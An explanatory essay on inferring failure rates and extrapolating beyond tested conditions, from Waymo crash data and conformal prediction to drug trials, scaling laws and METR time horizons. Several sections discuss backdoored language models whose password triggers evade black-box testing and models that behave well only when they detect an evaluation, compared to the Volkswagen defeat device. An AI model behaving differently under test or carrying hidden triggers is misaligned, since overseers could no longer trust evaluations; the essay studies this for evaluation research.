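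Waymo's 270 million miles don't yet meet RAND's test. The total is slightly short, and the headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show that there were no deaths. A single death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. RAND's benchmark is also a national average that includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few for a precise comparison.

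The claim about serious crashes is much stronger, because more of them were expected. Waymo's earlier figures, which cover 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, show 35 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 92%. This implies 3 crashes instead of 38. By the extended rule, 3 observed crashes are compatible with a true average of up to about 7.8, which is about a fifth of 38, so chance is a poor explanation of the difference.

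The comparison could be unfair, because Waymo's staff produced it and chose the methods. But they published those methods in peer-reviewed papers and took the crashes from federally required reports, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. They also adjusted the human figures for where in each city the cars drive most. They could not adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes drunk drivers, so beating it does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person. But human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Waymo corrected for this in its figure for all injuries but not in its figure for serious injuries, so the second figure probably makes the cars look slightly worse than they are.

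Evidence from outside the company supports the same conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, reports a study that found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

The record therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver would have had on the same streets. It also supports a forecast for those streets if the cars stay much the same. But the miles come from many versions of the software, and strictly, a new version starts with none. Waymo pools the miles because dividing them by version would leave too few crashes in each group. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars have driven only on city roads that the company had mapped beforehand, so the record provides little evidence about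 how they would perform on unmapped country lanes.

### Fixing the failure rate in advance

All these methods assess how often a system fails without changing the system. In *conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, the user instead chooses an acceptable error rate, and the method makes each prediction vague enough to meet it.

Suppose a black box predicts how many hours a patient's fever will last. We try it on nine patients whom its makers did not use in building it, and find how far off it was each time. In order of size, the errors are 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.7, 3.5 and 6.0 hours. We want a range that contains the true answer at least 80% of the time, so the acceptable error rate $\alpha$ is 0.2. With $n$ patients, the method picks the error whose place in the order is

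$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The eighth error is 3.5 hours. If the box predicts 12 hours for a tenth patient, we report a range from 8.5 to 15.5 hours.

The guarantee has a short proof. If the tenth patient comes from the same source as the other nine, the tenth error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, and when it is, it can't exceed 3.5 hours. The proof uses no facts about fevers or the box, so the guarantee holds for a useless box as well as a good one. But a useless box makes large errors, so its ranges are too wide to be much use.

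The only assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the ten patients was equally likely. This is slightly weaker than independence, but it still fails if the tenth patient arrives during an epidemic of a new disease.

The 80% is also an average over patients, so the ranges could be right much less often for some groups. If four patients in five are adults and the ranges are right for 95% of them, the overall figure would be 80% even if the ranges were right for only 20% of the children. The 80% is an average over many possible sets of nine patients too, so a particular set can, by chance, give ranges that are too narrow.

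The method also doesn't make rare failures easier to exclude. If we asked for 99% with nine patients, $k$ would be 10, but we would have only nine errors, so the only range we could justify would be "any number of hours". Limiting the error rate to one in a billion requires at least 999,999,999 test cases. Someone who can check each answer as it arrives may not need an error rate, but nobody has time to check each of a flight computer's answers.

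### Forecasts from near misses

The error for the tenth patient has a one in ten chance of being the largest so far. Conformal prediction gives that chance but not how large the error would be. Forecasting its size requires an assumption about how the largest error grows as the number of cases increases.

Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, made such an assumption about language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries before release, and users may then send it billions. A test of 1,000 queries with no bad answers puts an upper limit of about 0.3% on the rate of bad answers, which would still allow 3 million of them in a billion queries.

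A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can lead to a harmless answer one time and a dangerous one the next. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each query's *elicitation probability* $p$, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, rather than just recording whether one answer was bad. This probability is tiny for most queries, but much higher for some than for others.

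They convert each probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises as $p$ rises. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, the highest scores should often follow a simple pattern. If we plot the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score against the score itself, the far end of the plot is roughly a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

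With made-up numbers, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the largest elicitation probability is $10^{-6}$ and the tenth largest is $10^{-9}$. Going from the top hundredth of queries to the top thousandth cuts the exponent by a third, from 9 to 6. If the straight line continues, each further tenfold increase in queries cuts it by another third, to 4, then 2.7, then 1.8. The worst query in a million would then have an elicitation probability of about $10^{-1.8}$, or one in 60. The forecast would be that some user was likely to get a bad answer, even though the test produced none.

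Jones and colleagues tried this on behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and choosing actions that would gain the model more power. They made forecasts from small sets of queries and checked them against results from sets up to a thousand times larger. Most forecasts of the worst query's risk came within a factor of ten of the measured value. A developer could use such a forecast to judge whether to expect trouble in the first week or perhaps never, but it is too rough for a target like the one for aircraft. Forecasting from a thousand queries to a billion would also mean a millionfold increase, a thousand times the largest increase tested.

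The forecast assumes that users will send the same mix of queries as the testers did, but people who are trying to make a model misbehave do not pick their queries at random. It also assumes that the worst queries lie on the same line as the nearly bad ones. A model that someone had secretly trained to misbehave on a particular password could, like the keypad with the six-digit code, behave perfectly on every query without the password and leave no near misses from which to forecast.

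## From tested conditions to new ones

A measured failure rate applies to the mix of cases in which it was measured. Drug developers face this limit before the first human dose, when they have tested a drug on animals and want to know what it will do to people. The animal results would tell them if animals resembled people in every way that affects the drug, but it is hard to see how developers could know that without already knowing what the drug does in people.

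### The extrapolator's circle

LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, argued that an animal experiment can test a claim about humans only if the animal and the human share causal properties, those properties are connected to the effect being studied, and no other differences between them matter to that effect. They doubted that animals meet the last condition, because organs that do the same job often do it by different means. Rats, pigs and humans can all make phenol easier to excrete by attaching either sulphate or glucuronic acid to it. Humans process 80% of it with sulphate and 12% with glucuronic acid, rats process 45% and 40%, and pigs process 95% with glucuronic acid. Even in rats and mice, tests of whether a chemical causes cancer give the same result for only 70% of the substances tested. LaFollette and Shanks concluded that animal experiments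 are a good source of hypotheses about people but probably a poor way to test them.

A researcher could try to check whether the mechanisms match. Suppose a chemical causes cancer in rats by damaging a gene. Before relying on the rat study, we would want to know that the chemical damages the same gene in humans and that this damage leads to cancer in humans. But if we knew both, we would already know that the chemical causes cancer in humans, and the rat study would add nothing. Philosophers call this problem the *extrapolator's circle*, and *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) explains it clearly.

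The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a solution in 2008. A researcher first works out the mechanism in the animal, then compares the animal with humans only at the stages where they are likely to differ. Often a comparison at one late stage is enough, if every effect of the chemical must pass through that stage, because any earlier difference that matters would show up there.

Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by mould on stored food. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in adult mice, which neutralise its dangerous by-product before it does much damage to their DNA. People who ate contaminated food had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Researchers could compare the species at the stage of DNA damage, and they found damage characteristic of the poison in exposed people. They could therefore conclude that the rat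 was a better guide than the mouse without tracing every step from the food to the tumour in humans.

The method requires less knowledge of humans than the circle seems to require, but someone still has to judge where the species are likely to differ. That judgement is based on earlier comparisons of other drugs and organs, and it can be wrong.

### TGN1412

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men at a research unit in a London hospital received TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero had developed to treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times as large relative to body weight. Within about 90 minutes the men were seriously ill, and their organs then began to fail. All six survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

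The drug is an antibody that activates T cells, a type of white blood cell, by binding to a receptor on their surface called CD28. An antibody designed for a human receptor may not fit a monkey's, so binding was an obvious step to compare between the species. The developers found that the drug also bound to the monkeys' receptor.

The important difference was which cells carry the receptor. In 2010, British researchers reported that one group of T cells, which respond quickly to infections the body has had before, carry CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys used for the tests. The drug therefore could not bind to these cells in the monkeys, but in the volunteers it apparently made them release large amounts of inflammatory proteins.

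Researchers who compared only the stages that seemed likely to differ would therefore have missed the problem, unless they had thought to ask about this group of cells. Steel's advice to compare a late stage, such as the release of inflammatory proteins, is better because that comparison would cover differences nobody had thought of. But when researchers first added the dissolved drug to human blood cells, they saw no dangerous release. They saw it only later, when they fixed the antibody to a surface before adding the cells. A dish of blood cells is itself a model of the human body, so researchers have to extrapolate from it too.

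Khosrowi distinguishes between identifying effects that have already occurred and predicting those that have not, which helps to explain why aflatoxin was easier. People had already eaten the poison, so researchers could look for its later effects in human livers, but nobody had ever taken TGN1412. Khosrowi argues that Steel's method does little to help researchers predict the effects of something untried if they have only observational data, because the late stages have not happened yet.

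The trial's organisers could still have limited the harm. They gave the drug to the six men about ten minutes apart, so all of them had received it before the first reactions were clear. If they had dosed one man and waited a day, they would have seen the reaction that the monkey tests couldn't reveal, and one man would have been injured instead of six.

### Reweighting a result

Sometimes researchers know how two populations differ and can adjust for the difference. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when such an adjustment is valid. They complained that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", meaning that they usually list what might go wrong when a result is applied elsewhere but leave out the assumptions under which the result would hold.

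Their example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older. Here it is with invented numbers for a fever drug:

| | Under 60 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Fever gone in a day, with the drug | 80% | 50% |
| Fever gone in a day, without it | 60% | 45% |
| Share of patients in Los Angeles | 80% | 20% |
| Share of patients in New York | 40% | 60% |

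In Los Angeles, the drug raises the share of patients who recover in a day from 57% to 74%, an effect of 17 percentage points. To predict the effect in New York, we keep the results for each age group and change the weights:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here $y$ is recovery, $z$ is the age group and $do(x)$ means an intervention that gives everyone treatment $x$. The star marks New York. The formula gives a recovery rate of $0.4 \times 80\% + 0.6 \times 50\% = 62\%$ with the drug and $0.4 \times 60\% + 0.6 \times 45\% = 51\%$ without it. The predicted effect is 11 percentage points, calculated without a trial in New York.

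The arithmetic is easy, but it relies on the assumption that New Yorkers respond to the drug as Los Angeles patients of the same age do. The trial couldn't test this because it included no New Yorkers.

The formula can also fail if $z$ is the wrong kind of variable. Suppose nobody recorded age, but both cities tested how well patients spoke English, which tends to improve with age and has no effect on fevers. The scores are higher in New York, but we can't tell why from the scores alone. If New Yorkers are older, the drug will help fewer of them. If they learn the language younger and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the effect in New York is 17 points, and reweighting by language score would give the wrong number.

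It also fails if the treatment changes $z$. For example, the drugs in the CAST trial changed the number of extra heartbeats, so a doctor could not predict the drugs' effect by weighting patients according to how many they had beforehand. The weights would have to describe patients who had taken the drugs.

Pearl and Bareinboim's solution is to draw a diagram of what causes what and mark every variable whose causes might work differently in the new population. Their rules then show whether the trial's result can be carried over, and by which formula. If every variable is marked, we can't infer anything about the new population from the trial. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that its causes work the same way in both populations, and Pearl and Bareinboim accept that this assumption has to come from scientific knowledge.

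Khosrowi thinks this brings back the circle. Suppose extra tuition makes smaller classes more effective in one school district because pupils can go over what they have learned. In another district, pupils who need extra tuition are mocked for it and lose confidence, so tuition makes smaller classes less effective. Reweighting by the number of pupils who get tuition would then shift the prediction in the wrong direction. Researchers could discover this by varying both class size and tuition in the second district, but that experiment would directly measure the effect of class size there, which is what they were trying to predict.

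This objection is strong for schools, where much depends on local customs. It is weaker for the fever drug if trials in a dozen other cities have found the same results within each age group. Those trials give some reason to expect the same results in New York, although they include no New Yorkers either.

### Models that are equal until conditions change

As Trott argues in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, many difficulties in research on large language models are also questions about how far a finding extends. Engineers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the mix of conditions in which a system was tested and the mix in which it is used. In the simplest cases, they can reweight the test results to match the new mix. If a model misreads 2% of sharp photographs and 20% of blurred ones, and the share of blurred photographs rises from 10% to 50%, its error rate should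 rise from 3.8% to 11%. This estimate is possible only if someone has already tested the model on blurred photographs.

Engineers usually test a model on *held-out data*, which come from the same source as its training data but were not used to train it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that different models can do equally well on this test. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many such models.

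One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. At first almost everyone can catch the disease, and the number of infected people grows at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ is how many days they stay infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. If $\beta = 0.8$ and $D = 2$, the growth rate is 0.3 per day. If $\beta = 0.35$ and $D = 20$, it is also 0.3. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but at the peak about 8% of the population is infected in one and 58% in the other. A program that fits the model to early data will return one of these answers or something else, depending on where it starts its search.

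The researchers found the same problem in much larger systems. They trained 50 copies of an image-recognition model that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The copies recognised 75.9% of ordinary test photographs on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Pixelation alone doesn't explain why some copies did so much worse than others. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones.

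They also trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The copies performed about equally well on the kinds of camera used in training. Their scores varied more on an unfamiliar kind of camera, and two copies differed in how well their confidence matched their accuracy, though they had been equal on the familiar cameras. A clinic with a new camera could therefore get a better or worse system by luck, and it could not tell which from the usual test.

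Later work suggests that the problem is real but limited. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many kinds of image model and found that those that did better on familiar data usually did better on unfamiliar data too, though the pattern was weaker for some shifts, including one with images of tissue. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a test that separates good models from bad ones may still fail to separate 50 models with nearly identical scores. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the pattern can even reverse when training data contain errors and many irrelevant features, so that models with better scores on familiar data do worse on new data. For instance, a model can raise its score by memorising the errors, which may make it less accurate on new data.

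For language models the evidence is mixed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) illustrates the danger with two versions of a model that each answer 60% of questions correctly but are both right on only 20%, the smallest overlap possible at that accuracy. But van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 small language models from new seeds and found that training went much the same way in most of them, with a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far models with different seeds disagree about the next word. Larger models grew more alike late in training, while smaller ones never did. Even the larger ones agreed less reliably about rare words than about common ones.

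So scale may reduce the differences between copies, but these two studies measured ordinary training and prediction, where D'Amour's copies had also looked alike. A developer who retrains a model by the same recipe still has to repeat the tests under unusual conditions, because the earlier results came from a different copy.

### Conditions that are rare in the test

Engineers can't test under a condition that never comes up. Suppose a model behaves badly only when its input contains some trigger, and the trigger appears in one of every 10,000 test inputs. The chance that 1,000 random tests include it at least once is

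$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

If a trigger appears in one of every 10,000 test inputs, it takes about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of including it, by the rule of three. Missing it is dangerous because the trigger may be far more common in use than in testing. If it were equally rare in use, missing it might not matter much. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow and whose owner lives where it snows all winter.

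His preprint puts a lower limit on the error that a tester must risk when estimating how often a model does harm. Suppose a safe model never does harm, and an unsafe one does harm whenever it meets a trigger but otherwise gives the same outputs. The trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 but in one real use in ten, so the unsafe model does harm in 10% of uses. After 1,000 tests there is a 90.5% chance that the trigger has not come up, and the tester then has the same results for either model. An estimate of 3% would be three points too high for the safe model and seven points too low for the unsafe one, an average error of five points. Any other estimate between 0 and 10% gives the same average. The average error over the two models is therefore at least $0.905 \times 5$, or about 4.5 points.

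Srivastava's own formula is

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

where $m$ is the number of tests, $\varepsilon$ is how often the trigger appears in them, $\delta$ is how often it appears in use and $L$ is how much more harm the model does when it appears. This gives 2.3 points for the same example. It is half the figure above because his proof takes a looser step, so the limit he proves is correct but could be stronger.

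Choosing each test in light of earlier results can help a tester. For example, an engineer who suspects that snow is a problem can test the car in snow. But Srivastava shows that if the triggers are scattered at random among the possible inputs, no strategy has more than an $m\varepsilon$ chance of finding one in $m$ tests, which is 10% here. Such triggers would usually be just as rare in use, so the unavoidable error is also much smaller. To show that a trigger can be hidden from every practical test and still be common in use, he has to assume that someone holds a secret key that produces it, and he relies on standard but unproven assumptions from cryptography.

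These are worst-case results, and Srivastava says they do not show that ordinary trained models behave this way. They also assume that the unsafe model gives no hint, on other inputs, of the condition that triggers its unsafe behavior. Forecasting from near misses relies on such hints, so it may work on many real models to which these results do not apply.

Srivastava also argues that access to a model's internals gets around the barrier. He compares a tester who sees only outputs with an auditor who has a *probe*, a tool that reads the model's internal state and reports, with known accuracy, whether the trigger is active. The comparison is unfair because he gives samples from real use to the auditor but not to the tester. If the trigger appears in one real use in ten, a tester with such samples but no internal access has a 95% chance of encountering it within 29 of them. Much of the auditor's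 advantage could therefore come from the samples rather than the probe.

The proof also has a gap. With a perfect probe, his formula requires about 39,500 samples from real use and as many from the tests to keep the error within five points at 95% confidence. The auditor is supposed to use the test samples to estimate how much harm the model does when triggered, but only about four of them would contain a trigger. The proof wrongly counts all 39,500 toward that estimate. Internal access may still be valuable, but this result is weak evidence for its value.

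### Systems that respond to the test

It is harder to infer how a system will behave in new conditions if it can detect a test, because the test itself may change what it does. Testing a car in dry weather does not raise this problem, since the test has no effect on whether it snows.

In 2013 and 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They drove the cars with portable instruments attached in cities, on motorways and in the hills, and took one from Los Angeles to Seattle. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the official test, in which a car runs on rollers in a laboratory.

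The road measurements alone did not explain why the Volkswagens polluted more on the road than in the official test. A hot engine on a steep hill may pollute more without any deceit. But the diesel BMW polluted much less on similar roads, and regulators in California and at the federal Environmental Protection Agency pressed Volkswagen for an explanation. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software detected the official test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

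More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed the defeat device, because the Volkswagens were indistinguishable from clean cars in those tests. The researchers revealed the difference by adding a new kind of test.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes a similar argument about language models. If a model's behaviour can depend on signs that someone is testing it, then good behaviour in a finite set of tests can't show whether the model behaves well everywhere or only when it detects those signs. He trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, that complied perfectly when the input openly indicated a test but less reliably when the same purpose was only implied. This shows that such a model is possible, not that companies have released one. The argument doesn't require the model to intend to deceive, since a model that simply does better on questions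 written in the style of tests could produce the same results.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that checking such a model would require information beyond its inputs and outputs. The Volkswagen case suggests that this is too strong as practical advice. The researchers measured only exhaust, and they caught the software because they measured it in conditions that the software did not detect as a test. But they could not have proved that a car did not cheat in some other way on roads they had not tested.

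Real models often recognise tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) had measured this by asking models whether recorded conversations and tasks came from tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random test as more likely to be a test than a random case of real use about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Companies have released much stronger models since, so the 83% figure is probably out of date.

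A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, just as a student who knows she is sitting an exam may give the answers she would give anyway. To find out whether recognition affects a model's behaviour, a researcher has to change the signs of a test while keeping the task the same, much as the DeepMind researchers moved the reward pill without changing the floor. If the behaviour changes, the ordinary test results are a poor guide to real use. If it doesn't, the researcher has ruled out an effect only from the signs that were changed, and the model may respond to others that nobody noticed.

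Measuring behaviour in real use avoids having to guess the signs, but it may reveal a problem only after people have been harmed. Regulators could correct their mistake years after letting millions of cars onto the road, though the extra pollution harmed people in the meantime. TGN1412 caused injury at its first real use, so measuring its effects then came too late to prevent the harm.

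## Forecasting systems that are new or not yet built

Nobody had taken TGN1412 before the London trial, but the drug existed, so researchers could at least test it on blood cells in a dish. People also have to plan around things that nobody can test yet, such as a power station that will open in fifteen years or an AI model that a company will train next year. A forecaster can start from a *reference class*, a group of similar things that have a record, and look at how those turned out. A forecaster can also extend the trend in a quantity that people have measured for years, such as the cost of solar panels.

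### Choosing the class

Take solar panels, and pretend that they have no price history. They generate electricity, so they could belong with wind turbines and geothermal plants. They also consist of semiconductors, so they could belong with transistors and memory chips. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, list how fast the costs of 66 technologies changed. Averaging the rates within a class gives very different forecasts:

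| Reference class | Cost after ten years, as a share of today's |
|---|---|
| Transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes | 0.9% |
| Geothermal power, concentrating solar plants and wind turbines | 59% |
| The same three energy technologies and nuclear power | 93% |
| What solar panels did on average | 37% |

The records cover different years, so this is only an illustration, but the highest forecast is about a hundred times the lowest.

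Prices alone do not show which class is right, but knowing how the technologies work helps. Transistors got cheaper largely because engineers made them smaller and fitted more onto each chip. A solar panel has to be large to catch much sunlight, which is a reason to expect slower progress. It is harder to decide whether to include nuclear power, which also generates electricity but whose costs rose. Including it changes the forecast from a fall of 41% to a fall of 7%. A forecaster with no good reason to leave it out should probably report both figures.

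### A random walk with drift

Once a technology has a few years of prices, a forecaster can use those instead. Farmer and Lafond treat the cost as a *random walk with drift*. If $y_t$ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year $t$, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the drift, the average change per year, and $n_t$ is a random shock. A drift of −0.10 means costs fall by about 10% a year. The shocks accumulate, so a shortage that raises this year's price also raises the starting point for every later year.

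To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, they take the latest value of $y$ and add $\tau$ times the average of the last $m$ yearly changes. Let $\hat{K}$ be the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, and let $r$ be the forecast's error divided by $\hat{K}$. The expected value of $r^2$ is then

$$E[r^2] = \left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)\times\frac{m-1}{m-3}$$

The term $\tau$ comes from future shocks. The term $\tau^2/m$ comes from not knowing the drift exactly, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction at the end accounts for having to estimate $\hat{K}$ as well. With a record of five yearly changes, the typical error is about 4.5 times the size of a typical yearly shock for a forecast five years ahead, and about 14 times for one twenty years ahead. With sixteen changes, the twenty-year figure falls to about 7. The terms $\tau$ and $\tau^2/m$ are equal when the forecast horizon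 is as long as the record. Beyond that, uncertainty about the drift contributes more error than future shocks do.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on historical costs, forecasting from each point in the past using only the five preceding yearly changes. They made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large, apparently because shocks carry over from one year to the next. The researchers added a single number for this carry-over and chose its value to match the errors, so the match in overall size is unsurprising. But one number could not fit all twenty horizons unless the errors already grew roughly as the formula predicts.

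Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. The adjusted model's central forecast for 2030 is about $0.15 per watt, but the range is wide, and the model gives about a 5% chance that panels will be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

The choice of class also weakens this test. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their full records showed no clear improvement. Someone forecasting the cost of nuclear power in 1960 could not have known to leave it out, so the test shows how well the method works for technologies that turned out to improve. They also found that technologies that improved faster had larger yearly shocks, which is a reason for caution about anything improving very quickly.

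A rival rule, Wright's law, ties cost to the total number of units ever produced instead of to the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two rules' errors mostly had the same sign and a similar size. When production grows at a steady rate, both rules predict nearly the same costs, so it is hard to tell from past prices which is right. The difference matters for policy, because a government can bring down the price of solar panels sooner by buying more of them if production is what makes them cheaper, but not if only time matters.

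### Loss and ability

Developers of language models extend trends in computing power, or *compute*, rather than in time. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word. Its *loss* is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that it gave to the word that actually came next. A word to which the model gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the total, and one to which it gave 10% adds 2.3. As compute $C$ grows, the loss tends to follow a *scaling law* such as

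$$L(C) = aC^{-b} + c$$

where developers estimate $a$, $b$ and $c$ from small models, and $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes an early success. The company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve of this kind to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute, and came close on most of them. But on another task, judging whether a bet had been sensible regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

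A particular ability is harder to predict than the loss because the loss averages over an enormous number of words, and the ability may matter for very few of them. Many tasks also require many correct steps in a row. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right with probability $q$, it solves the whole problem with probability $q^{20}$. Raising $q$ from 80% to 90% raises the success rate from 1% to 12%, and raising $q$ to 99% raises it to 82%. Someone who tested only the model with $q$ = 80% on 50 problems would probably see no successes, and so would have no trend to extrapolate.

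*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extend. The results depended heavily on details of the set-up. On a test of common-sense questions, scores improved smoothly for one research group's models but went up and down for another's, although the two groups had used some of the same training text. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which training data looked better.

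Other researchers have found more predictable patterns. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that loss corresponds to ability across changes in a model's size and design, as long as the training data stay the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute under controlled conditions. These findings are compatible with the 39%, because Lourie and colleagues studied current practice, and they think better methods may make more tasks predictable. But a company planning its next model often changes the data and the training method along with the compute, so it needs a reason to think that a curve from its old models still applies.

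### A forecast of time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete, mostly in software. It times people on the tasks, or estimates how long they would take, and then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve gives the probability of completing a task that takes a person time $t$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

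When $t = h$, the probability of success is one half, so $h$ is the model's *50% time horizon*. The number $\beta$ determines how quickly this probability falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. If horizons double every $d$ days, the forecast for that date is

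$$60 \text{ minutes} \times 2^{346/d}$$

In March 2025 METR reported that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the original report also raised the possibility that they may have doubled faster in 2024, every three to five months, based on only six data points. In January 2026 METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

| Doubling time | When METR published it | Forecast for 5 February 2026 |
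|---|---|---|
| About seven months (taken as 207 days) | March 2025 | 3.2 hours |
| Three to five months | March 2025 | 5 to 14 hours |
| 89 days | January 2026 | 15 hours |

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, so the long trend's forecast was too low by a factor of almost four. The 89-day trend came much closer, but nobody could have used it in February 2025 because METR fitted it to models that came out later. The best forecast available at the time was the tentative one from 2024, and a careful forecaster might reasonably have ignored its six data points.

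METR also changed its method between the forecast and the outcome. In January 2026 it increased its suite from 170 tasks to 228, adopted new testing software and covered fewer models. Together, these changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. In March it corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' horizons, which cut some of them by 20%.

Even the figure of 12 hours is uncertain. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. METR found no sign that the model had memorised those few. Allowing for errors in the human times gives about 7 hours 40 minutes on the full set, though METR has little confidence in that adjustment. METR's estimated doubling time since 2023, 131 days, would have predicted 6.2 hours, so someone who trusts only the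 private tasks could conclude that progress had been much slower than the 12-hour figure suggests.

METR's task suites provide little evidence about how models perform on long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, the range the leading models passed through in 2025. The revised suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

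A horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long a model can work on its own, as METR (2026) has explained. A model may finish the same task much faster. The tasks also have answers that a computer can check, unlike much real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the horizon for real research is far shorter, based on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, he writes, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict.

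METR's newest results lend this some support. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work needed judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A correct forecast of time horizons can therefore still lead to a wrong forecast of useful research.

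### How the forecasters did

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within a few months of the survey, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The advance was smaller than the percentages suggest because, as a reader commented, GPT-5.2 solved 5 of the 15 problems and earlier models had between them already solved 3.

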